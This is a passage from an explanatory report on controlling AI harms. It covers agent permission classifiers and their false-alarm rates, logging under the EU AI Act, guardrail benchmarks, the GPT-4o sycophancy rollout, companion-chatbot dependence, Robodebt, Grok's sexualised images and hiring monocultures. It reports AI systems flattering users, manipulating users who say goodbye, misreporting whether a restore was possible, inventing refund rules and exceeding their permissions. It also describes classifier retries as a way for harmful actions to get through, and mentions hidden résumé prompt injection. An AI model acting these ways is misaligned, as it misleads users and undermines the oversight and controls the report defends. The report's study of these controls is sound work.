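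Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. In a separate study, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

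Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask users for approval less often. It may also help to ask about larger decisions, since users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of single actions. Some of that difference could be because plans have more problems. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people still review the individual actions.

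### Logs and Article 12

Nobody can reconstruct what an agent did without a log, although a log doesn't prevent anything by itself. For each step, it should record the proposed action, the data the agent had already read, the rule that applied, the decision, and the name of anyone who approved the action. Software outside the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as when Replit's agent was wrong about whether a restore was possible.

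The rules change too, so the log needs to record which version was in force. Joshi and colleagues store a digital fingerprint of the whole rule set with every decision. Their log omits the values of the data the agent handled, which protects privacy but prevents an investigator from fully reproducing a decision. Kaptein and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the decisions but making the contents of each step available only for investigating an incident.

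Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in operation and track its performance after release. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk requirements.

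Some companies rent an agent from a supplier that gives them logs but no way to intercept the agent's actions. They can use the logs to detect harm and complain to the supplier, but they cannot prevent the harm themselves. Before signing a contract, an organisation that needs to prevent harm should check that it will be able to intercept actions.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. An alarm detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 1,009 flagged actions, or 0.9%, are harmful. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours.

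If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When harm is rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. The table applies the formula to the same 100,000 actions. The middle rows use the rates Anthropic measured for the two stages of its classifier, a quick check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that re-examines what the first flags.

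| Alarm | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Quick check only (93.4%, 8.5%) | 9.3 | 8,499 | 0.1% |
| Both checks (83%, 0.4%) | 8.3 | 400 | 2% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Even the two-stage classifier would produce about 48 false alarms for every real one. A deployer can improve the ratio by applying the alarm only where mistakes are serious. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions are irreversible, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the first alarm in the table checked only those 2,000, it would catch about 7 of the 8 and produce 20 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. It would miss the two harmful actions outside that group.

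Another option is to send the alarm back to the agent. In Anthropic's system, a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm then leads to one more attempt instead of taking up a person's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one command will probably block a similar one, but the added risk is still a reason to keep the limit on retries low.

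### Stopping and undoing

A stop switch should cancel the agent's credentials as well as close its window, because programs it has already started may keep running. The deployer also needs to decide what happens to unfinished work. If an agent stops halfway through 200 payments, someone must be able to find out which 100 went through before anyone restarts it.

The control software can fail too. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that agents stop working when the policy engine is unavailable, at least where regulation requires the control. This makes the engine a single point of failure, so a hospital or bank that depends on its agents would need a backup engine.

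The best test of stopping and undoing a system's actions comes from simulated robots. In 1,000 trials, the system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, but simpler filters did about as well. The system's advantage came when conditions changed during an action that had been safe at the start. In those cases, monitoring reduced the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of attempts to recover succeeded. A check before the action is therefore not enough for tasks that take a while, although these results may not hold for real machines.

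Office software can often delay an action instead of reversing it. A database can mark records as deleted and erase them a week later, and an email system can hold messages for ten minutes. Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them, and PocketOS's agent was able to reach the backups.

### Whether guardrails make whole tasks safer

Without extra controls, agents have a poor record in safety tests. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, ran 16 agents through 2,000 test cases, and none scored above 60% for safety. Those models are long out of date, but the result explains why so many researchers began to build guardrails, which screen an agent's actions as it works.

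Enforced checks work better than instructions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compares the two in 580 scenarios and finds that a guardrail raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points more than instructions in the prompt did. The guardrail corrected about 20% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Many of those failures were ordinary errors, such as skipping a necessary step, so only part of the gain is in safety.

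How a guardrail responds also matters. When Mou and colleagues gave agents feedback on a suspicious action instead of ending the task, harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and the agents completed about 10% more of their legitimate work under prompt injection.

A guardrail that judges single actions well may do little to prevent harm over a complete task. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave a computer-use agent 45 ordinary tasks in which a convenient shortcut would cause damage, such as overwriting somebody's file. The best guardrail had judged 79.9% of single actions correctly in a separate test. On the full tasks, it reduced unsafe completions only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), a difference that could easily be chance, and the number of tasks completed safely did not change.

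The gap may be partly because the guardrail performed worse on actions from these tasks than on the rest of its test. The damage depended on details such as what else was in a folder, and the action looked like normal progress. A permission setting that stopped the agent from overwriting existing files would not have required anyone to recognise the danger.

A guardrail may also get credit for detecting a harm even if it raises the alarm only after the agent has sent the data. *DreamGuard* (2026) therefore separately reports the share of unsafe runs in which the first intervention came before the first hazardous step. A buyer should ask for this figure, since an alarm after that step cannot prevent the harm.

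No single benchmark yet covers everything a buyer needs to know about a guardrail. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls for one that would measure how many of the safety rules a system can check, how much delay the checks add, how often the agent completes tasks both safely and correctly, and whether the results hold for other agents and tasks. Until one exists, deployers have to test a guardrail on their own agent, with that agent's permissions and a realistic mix of harmless tasks.

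### Article 15 and the standards for agents

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must withstand errors, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make it robust. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, which Kaptein and colleagues reasonably take to include prompt injection. But Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider cannot tell from the text whether a guardrail that misses 17% of overreaching actions is good enough.

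Technical standards could fill this gap, but most standards for agents do not exist yet. According to Joshi and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework sets out how organisations should govern, map, measure and manage risks, but leaves the choice of runtime mechanism to them. Guidance that US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, though banks remain responsible for governing those systems.

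Joshi and colleagues also cite more specific advice from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in allied countries. The agencies recommend checking the rules each time an agent uses a tool, not just when the agent starts. Their advice supports the case for runtime checks, and they have no commercial interest in selling them.

Most of this work concerns one organisation's agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government published in August 2026, covers agents that interact across organisational boundaries. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' introduction, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes the report as a framework that maps selected risks and controls and identifies who can act on them. The report's premise is that individually safe and reliable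 agents may not form a safe and reliable system (Gradient Institute, *New report on risks and controls for AI agents*).

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank where an information barrier separates advisers from traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but restricted information may cross the barrier. The bank can detect this if one policy engine keeps a record for both agents.

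Two companies have no such shared record. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent repeats an order if it receives no confirmation within an hour, and the supplier's sales agent treats every message as a new order. If the confirmations are late, the shop may receive five deliveries, although neither agent has broken a rule. The shop could cap its daily orders, and the supplier could reject repeated order numbers. The two companies should also agree in advance on who can halt the exchange, which logs they will share and who pays for extra deliveries.

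## Harms that appear over many uses or come from the purpose itself

The five controls mostly apply to one system, one organisation or one decision at a time. They miss some harms that build up over months or come from decisions spread over many organisations, and some that occur when a system does what its owner intended or a feature works as designed.

| Harm | Why the five controls catch it late | Measure that fits |
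|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Each reply looks acceptable, and tests before release are short | Staged release, post-deployment monitoring, incident reporting |
| A system with an unlawful or unjust purpose | The system can do its task correctly and still do wrong | Legal review before building, and refusal |
| Sexual images of people who did not consent | The image doesn't show whether the person consented | Removal of the feature, or prohibition |
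| The same people rejected by many employers | Each employer has only its own decisions | Monitoring by the supplier or a regulator |

### The over-agreeable ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

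A change in training was part of the cause. During training, OpenAI's models write answers, the company rates them with several reward signals, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

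The company had tested the update in four ways:

| Test | What it measured | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | The people at risk had no bad intent |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead |
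| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | These users liked the new version |

The A/B test and the training both treated users' approval as evidence of quality, so a model trained to win approval was likely to pass the test. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

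OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the faulty version probably reached many millions of them before it was withdrawn.

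OpenAI then said it would let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, considered an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and promised to publish each update's known limitations.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Sycophancy can appear in a single conversation, but dependence takes longer to develop. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use companion chatbots, found emotional dependence alongside harm in the relationship 25 times, making it the third most common pattern. Users turned to the chatbot more and more for reassurance, and some were hurt when its behaviour changed. One was sad that an AI seemed to be the only one they could confide in.

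It is less clear whether chatbots leave people worse off overall. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which lonely people turned to AI companions, whose continued use could deepen their isolation. But *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

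*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. The trial is better evidence about causes than a survey of people who chose to use a companion, but it may reveal little about the effects of confiding in a chatbot every night for a year.

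Some design choices are easier to judge. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six companion apps emotionally manipulated users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics increased engagement, so they would have looked like an improvement in an A/B test that measured usage.

The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye may not meet that condition. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These duties address some of the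 worst outcomes but do not limit how dependent users become on the chatbot.

### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands it only if the results are acceptable. For slow harms, the length of a stage matters more than its size. Suppose one user in 5,000 develops a serious dependence, but never before the sixth week. A two-week stage with five million users would include no cases, while a ten-week stage with 50,000 users would include about ten. The developer also needs a comparison group on the old version, since some people might have become dependent without the new version.

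Post-deployment monitoring has to follow the same people over months. It should examine the heaviest users separately, because *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* notes that emotional conversations appear to be concentrated among more engaged users. An average over all users could therefore look healthy while a small group gets worse. Hours of use alone are a poor measure, so the developer should also ask a sample of users whether they have tried to cut down and how often they see friends.

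Incident reporting collects individual cases from users, families and doctors. A useful report gives the model version, how long the person had used it, what happened and how the company responded. Most people never report anything, so forty reports might represent forty cases or four thousand. Reports are therefore good evidence that a harm occurs, but estimating how often requires monitoring. From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

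Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research on users of the companion app Replika who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o after a few days with little risk of causing such loss. After a year, a developer would need to give notice and make the change gradually.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used a simple automated calculation called income averaging and did not depend on machine learning. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

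Suppose a student receives benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight. Her tax record shows A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She received the right amount, because her entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight. But averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and hid it, so the scheme demands money she does not owe.

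*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but it may use a broader definition.

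A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the Robodebt scheme from August 2022 to July 2023. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and received more than 10,000 exhibits. In the preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The Commission found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

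The calculation would have been unlawful however well it was tested. The program would have passed a test against its specification, because the tax records could be accurate and the division correct. A more thorough test could have compared the debts with people's payslips and found that many were false. But even if averaging had produced the right debt in 95% of cases, the government would still have had no evidence of what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight, which it needed before it could demand repayment.

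Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that Robodebt continued even though many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. A successful appeal could correct one person's debt, but the government kept applying the same method to everyone else.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, well above the amount the government had pursued.

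### Legal review and refusal

A legal review would have cost far less if it had taken place before anyone built the system and had been able to stop it. The reviewer should ask:

1. Which law gives the organisation the power to make this decision?
2. What does that law require it to establish about each person?
3. Does the system's output establish those facts, or only suggest where to look?
4. Who has to prove what, and can the people affected realistically do it?

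The third question was crucial for Robodebt because an average could reasonably be used to choose which files to check, but it could not establish a debt. The fourth matters because disadvantage, disability or distress left some people unable to respond to the letters, as Community Legal Centres Australia describes.

Legal advice alone was not enough. The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful. An organisation should therefore put legal advice in writing and let someone outside the project refuse to approve the system. If a tribunal rejects the method, the organisation should suspend the system, not just correct that one case.

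A legal review will not stop an AI system whose purpose is lawful but unjust. An official or supplier can refuse to build it, but another supplier may accept the contract, so lasting protection depends on changing the law.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to create sexualised images of real people. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports on a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The study found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The last figure is uncertain because another AI model, Google's Gemini, estimated the ages. Minimal attire does not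 by itself make an image illegal.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, including one that requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. This can prevent harm because the platform has to consider how people will misuse a feature before they have it. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

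In October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Grok's developer had by then stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from generating pornographic content. Reuters had earlier found that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users told it the people shown had not consented.

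A filter has difficulty catching sexual images made without consent because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its use. Software may recognise nudity, but whether an image is lawful or abusive can depend on consent. A company therefore has to choose a broader rule, such as refusing all requests to undress someone in an uploaded photograph.

| Measure | What it does | What it can miss | What it can block by mistake |
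|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks requests or images that it recognises as sexual | Reworded requests and borderline images | Medical images, or images made with consent |
| Removal of the feature | Stops the product from altering photographs of people | Other products with the same feature | Harmless edits, such as a new background |
| Prohibition | Makes it illegal to supply or use certain systems | Suppliers that ignore the law | Lawful tools that cautious suppliers withdraw |

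Removal is the best choice when a company cannot make a feature's filter reliable and the feature has little other value. The company can remove it within hours, without waiting for a legislature. Prohibition is needed for "nudification" apps because their suppliers have no reason to remove the feature they sell.

### The EU ban

The EU ban on such systems has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Union prohibits a company from supplying a system in two situations:

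- The company intends the system to produce this material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user or deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so someone who uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary pictures does not violate it.

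The ban does not apply to partly nude images in which the intimate parts are covered, although such images were part of the outrage that led to it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the Grok images included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Those pictures would probably fall outside the ban, as might many of the images that AI Forensics counted.

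The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. Its guidelines on the ban were still a draft open for comment until 8 January 2027.

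Enforcement has started slowly. According to UA.News, nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still reachable on the first day of the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The first day is too soon to judge the ban, but a site whose operators ignore it will probably stay online until an authority acts against the site or against the services that lead people to it.

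### When many employers reject the same people

A harm can also be spread across organisations that each do nothing unusual. Suppose the same 100 people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 40 of them. If all three use the same model and threshold, they reject the same 40 people, whereas if they decide independently, only about six people are rejected by all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%).

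| | Same model | Independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by each employer | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Total rejections | 120 | 120 |
| People rejected by all three | 40 | About 6 |

In both cases, an employer's records show 40 rejections, and its impact ratios could be perfect. No bias test by a single employer can distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the other two employers did with the same people.

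Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) described how it could lead to the same people being rejected everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured it with data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games. The data covered about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

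For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The researchers count not being recommended as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to consider the ones who weren't recommended. The games were largely the same for every job, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

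If job j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, independent decisions would lead all k jobs to reject this share of people:

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applicants for a job. If those decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four jobs would receive no recommendation. In fact, 10% received none. This comparison is rough, because people who apply more often may differ from other applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues used each job's own rejection rate and found the same pattern for every number of applications. Of those who applied to ten jobs, 4% received no recommendation.

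As a check, the researchers applied the formula to the earlier experiment with fictitious applications to large US companies, and it predicted the rejections accurately. This supports their view that the excess comes from a shared supplier rather than from hiring in general, although the two datasets differ in the kinds of job and the countries they cover.

Pooled data also hid racial gaps at pymetrics. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City's bias audits, which may pool several employers' data, could miss such gaps.

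### Whether shared rejection is unfair

The people rejected everywhere may be unsuited to the work. Bommasani and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. But when they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, though the recommendations could be for jobs in another country or an unrelated field. When the researchers simulated a more realistic search, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

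*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines when the excluded people have a fair complaint. Under the argument it sets out, they could reasonably reject the whole arrangement if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to other people. In the three-employer example, independent decisions do better on this test. The number of rejections stays at 120, but far fewer people have no chance at all, and long unemployment does more damage than one rejection.

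The right control is monitoring by someone who can link one person's applications across employers. The supplier can already do this, and could compare the actual share of people rejected everywhere they applied with the share the formula predicts. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to seek access to this data and legislators to consider giving researchers a right to it, as the EU has done for large social networks. They worry that their own findings may discourage suppliers from sharing data voluntarily.

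An employer can take smaller steps, such as asking its supplier how many other employers use the same model and whether applicants may retake the test. It can also have a recruiter consider a random sample of the people the model rejected. Switching suppliers may help less than expected, because models from different companies can make similar decisions if they share training data or an underlying model.

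### Too late, or too strict

People object to these measures for two opposite reasons. One is that monitoring, incident reports and court rulings work only after someone has been harmed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made this argument for the EU ban on non-consensual "nudification" apps. In remarks quoted by the Romanian article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, she said that removing content after the damage is done is far from enough.

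The objection is strongest where people could have foreseen the harm. Lawyers could have assessed Robodebt before it began, and the harm from a nudification app was predictable before release. The objection is weaker for harms that nobody knows how to test for in advance. Those harms are often found only after release, whether in a small group or among all users. If OpenAI had limited its update to 1% of weekly users, about five million people would have been exposed to it instead of up to 500 million.

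The other objection is that restrictions block useful systems. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mostly about risks, cites a study in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A general ban would take this relief away from people who may have few alternatives. The evidence on dependence is too mixed to justify such a ban, but a regulator could prohibit companions from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye without restricting the rest of the product.

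AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, raised a similar concern while lawmakers were still drafting the EU ban. It argued that open-source developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or get around the safeguards. The final law partly matches this position. It requires general-purpose image generators to have only reasonable and adequate safeguards, and open-source release is a factor in deciding what corrections a developer must make. But the safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them, so a developer who ignores a simple, widely known workaround could still break the law.

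## Assigning controls to three example systems

Most organisations cannot ban a product or find out how other employers treated the same applicants, but they can choose the controls on the systems they run. For any system, the organisation lists the harms, answers the five questions about each one (cause, visibility, timing, rule and repair), and picks a main control and a supporting one. It also records what evidence would show that the controls work, who is responsible for them, and which event should prompt it to reconsider the choice. The first two systems below are invented, and the third follows an example by Koch.

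### A résumé screener

Suppose an employer gets 8,000 applications a year and buys a tool that uses a language model to score each résumé and cover letter. Recruiters read the 2,000 applications that score 70 or more, and the other 6,000 applicants receive a rejection.

The most familiar harm is unequal selection rates between groups. It comes from the model or its data, shows up only across many applicants, and is rarely something the employer can repair afterwards. The main control is therefore a bias test before release, supported by a quarterly count of the recruiters' final decisions by group.

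An employer can easily delete names from the résumés, and this may help, but it doesn't replace the test. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined whether nine downloadable models could still infer ethnic and cultural background from the text of 620 résumés. When the clues were prominent, the models' scores reached the maximum of 1.000. Meaningful differences between models appeared only when the clues were faint.

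Replacing the model should prompt a review of the chosen controls, because it could change several gaps between demographic groups at once. Gao and colleagues found that racial and gender gaps tended to vary together. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White-coded names and the only one that significantly favoured men.

Giving the tool new powers, such as asking some applicants for more documents, should too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measured the fairness of agents' actions across 7,909 decisions by four models in three fields. It found an effect only in hiring, for three of the four models, and reports that this result needs replication. The tests used 12 or 24 matched sets of cases, but reliably detecting a moderate effect would take about 50.

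The second harm is rejecting a qualified person, such as an engineer whose foreign degree the model misreads. A competent recruiter can see this mistake from a single file, so the main control is human review on appeal. Many people never appeal, so recruiters should also read a random sample of rejections. If they find 15 mistakes in 300 files, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. That would mean roughly 150 to 450 wrong rejections a year.

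A third, less obvious harm is that the system may favor candidates whose cover letters were written by certain AI models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters and nine models judge them, for ten job descriptions with fifty candidates each. In the worst pairing of writer and judge, 1.8 of every 25 qualified candidates lost their place because of the model that wrote the letter. The employer could test for this by having several models rewrite the same application. Leaving cover letters out of the score would be simpler, and the employer could then test whether the same preference affects résumés.

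The fourth harm comes from an applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text. A runtime control fits because the user causes the harm, one file is enough to reveal it, and the rule is clear. The software can ignore any text that isn't visible on the page. As a supporting control, recruiters read each shortlisted résumé.

### A customer-service chatbot

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year. It answers questions about fares and refunds and can look up bookings, but it cannot make payments.

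One likely harm is an invented refund rule. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. The refund cost the airline only US$482, plus legal costs, but the case damaged its reputation and it suspended the chatbot.

Anyone who knows the policy can recognise this error from a single answer, but the customer usually reads the answer before staff could check it. Because the airline already has the correct wording, the main control is software that recognises refund questions and displays the approved text instead of the model's own version. Staff then read a weekly sample of conversations to find refund questions the software missed.

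A second harm is that the chatbot could disclose one customer's booking to another. The cause is the setting, and the disclosure can't be undone, so data governance comes first. After a customer logs in, the software should give the chatbot only that customer's records. A filter for booking references and passport numbers is a useful second check.

The chatbot might also give worse answers to people who write in certain dialects, as Amazon's shopping assistant did. The airline should test for this bias by asking the same questions in several dialects. If it uses a language model to grade the answers, it has to test the grader too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested language models that grade call-centre staff, and found that irrelevant details about the customer changed the judgement in 9.64% of cases. The rate may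 be different for models that grade chatbots.

### A purchasing agent

Koch's example is an agent that searches approved vendor catalogues, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and writes to vendors. The company sets five requirements:

| Requirement | Koch's rating for runtime control | Where he would put the control |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, then a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
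| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | A gate that checks the amount and the approver's identity |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, then a check on each tool and action |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something has a traceable author, and the company can replay it | Medium to high | Logging during the run, then storage and review |

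The first two requirements suit runtime control because the rules are clear, and the vendor and amount are known before the order goes out. The €5,000 limit is illustrative and does not come from any standard. Koch adds that the vendor check is far easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials.

Supplier ranking is harder, and newer experiments suggest that the concern is real. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. Every model preferred some websites and avoided others.

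The researchers then paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases in which the model selected exactly one of the two. The model selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time when that item came from a website it preferred and the better one came from a website it avoided. The rate was 2% when the websites were reversed and 19% when both were neutral.

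No single purchase would reveal this, because a €3,000 order for a slightly worse product from an approved vendor passes every runtime check in Koch's example. The experiment covered consumer shopping, not company procurement, but a company can use the method by giving the agent the same quotes with the suppliers' names swapped.

The company can also reduce the problem through design. Song and colleagues found that hiding the source weakened the preference, as did adding information missing from the listing. A supplier's name may tell the agent something useful, such as a history of late deliveries, so the company could hide the name and give the delivery record as a separate field.

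The order of the quotes also matters. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, randomly rearranged products in a mock online shop. A product's position strongly affected the choices of all three main models, and telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason to shuffle the quotes and repeat the test after every update.

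The last harm is a poor price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buyer's share of the gain from a deal depended more reliably on the model's provider than on how capable the model was. It was 37.9% with OpenAI's flagship model and 91.4% with Alibaba's. If a buyer would pay up to €10,000 and the seller would accept as little as €8,000, those shares correspond to prices of about €9,242 and €8,172. A company that changes provider should therefore compare the new prices with those in past contracts.

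### The completed table

| System and harm | Main control | Supporting control | Evidence that it works | Owner | What reopens the choice |
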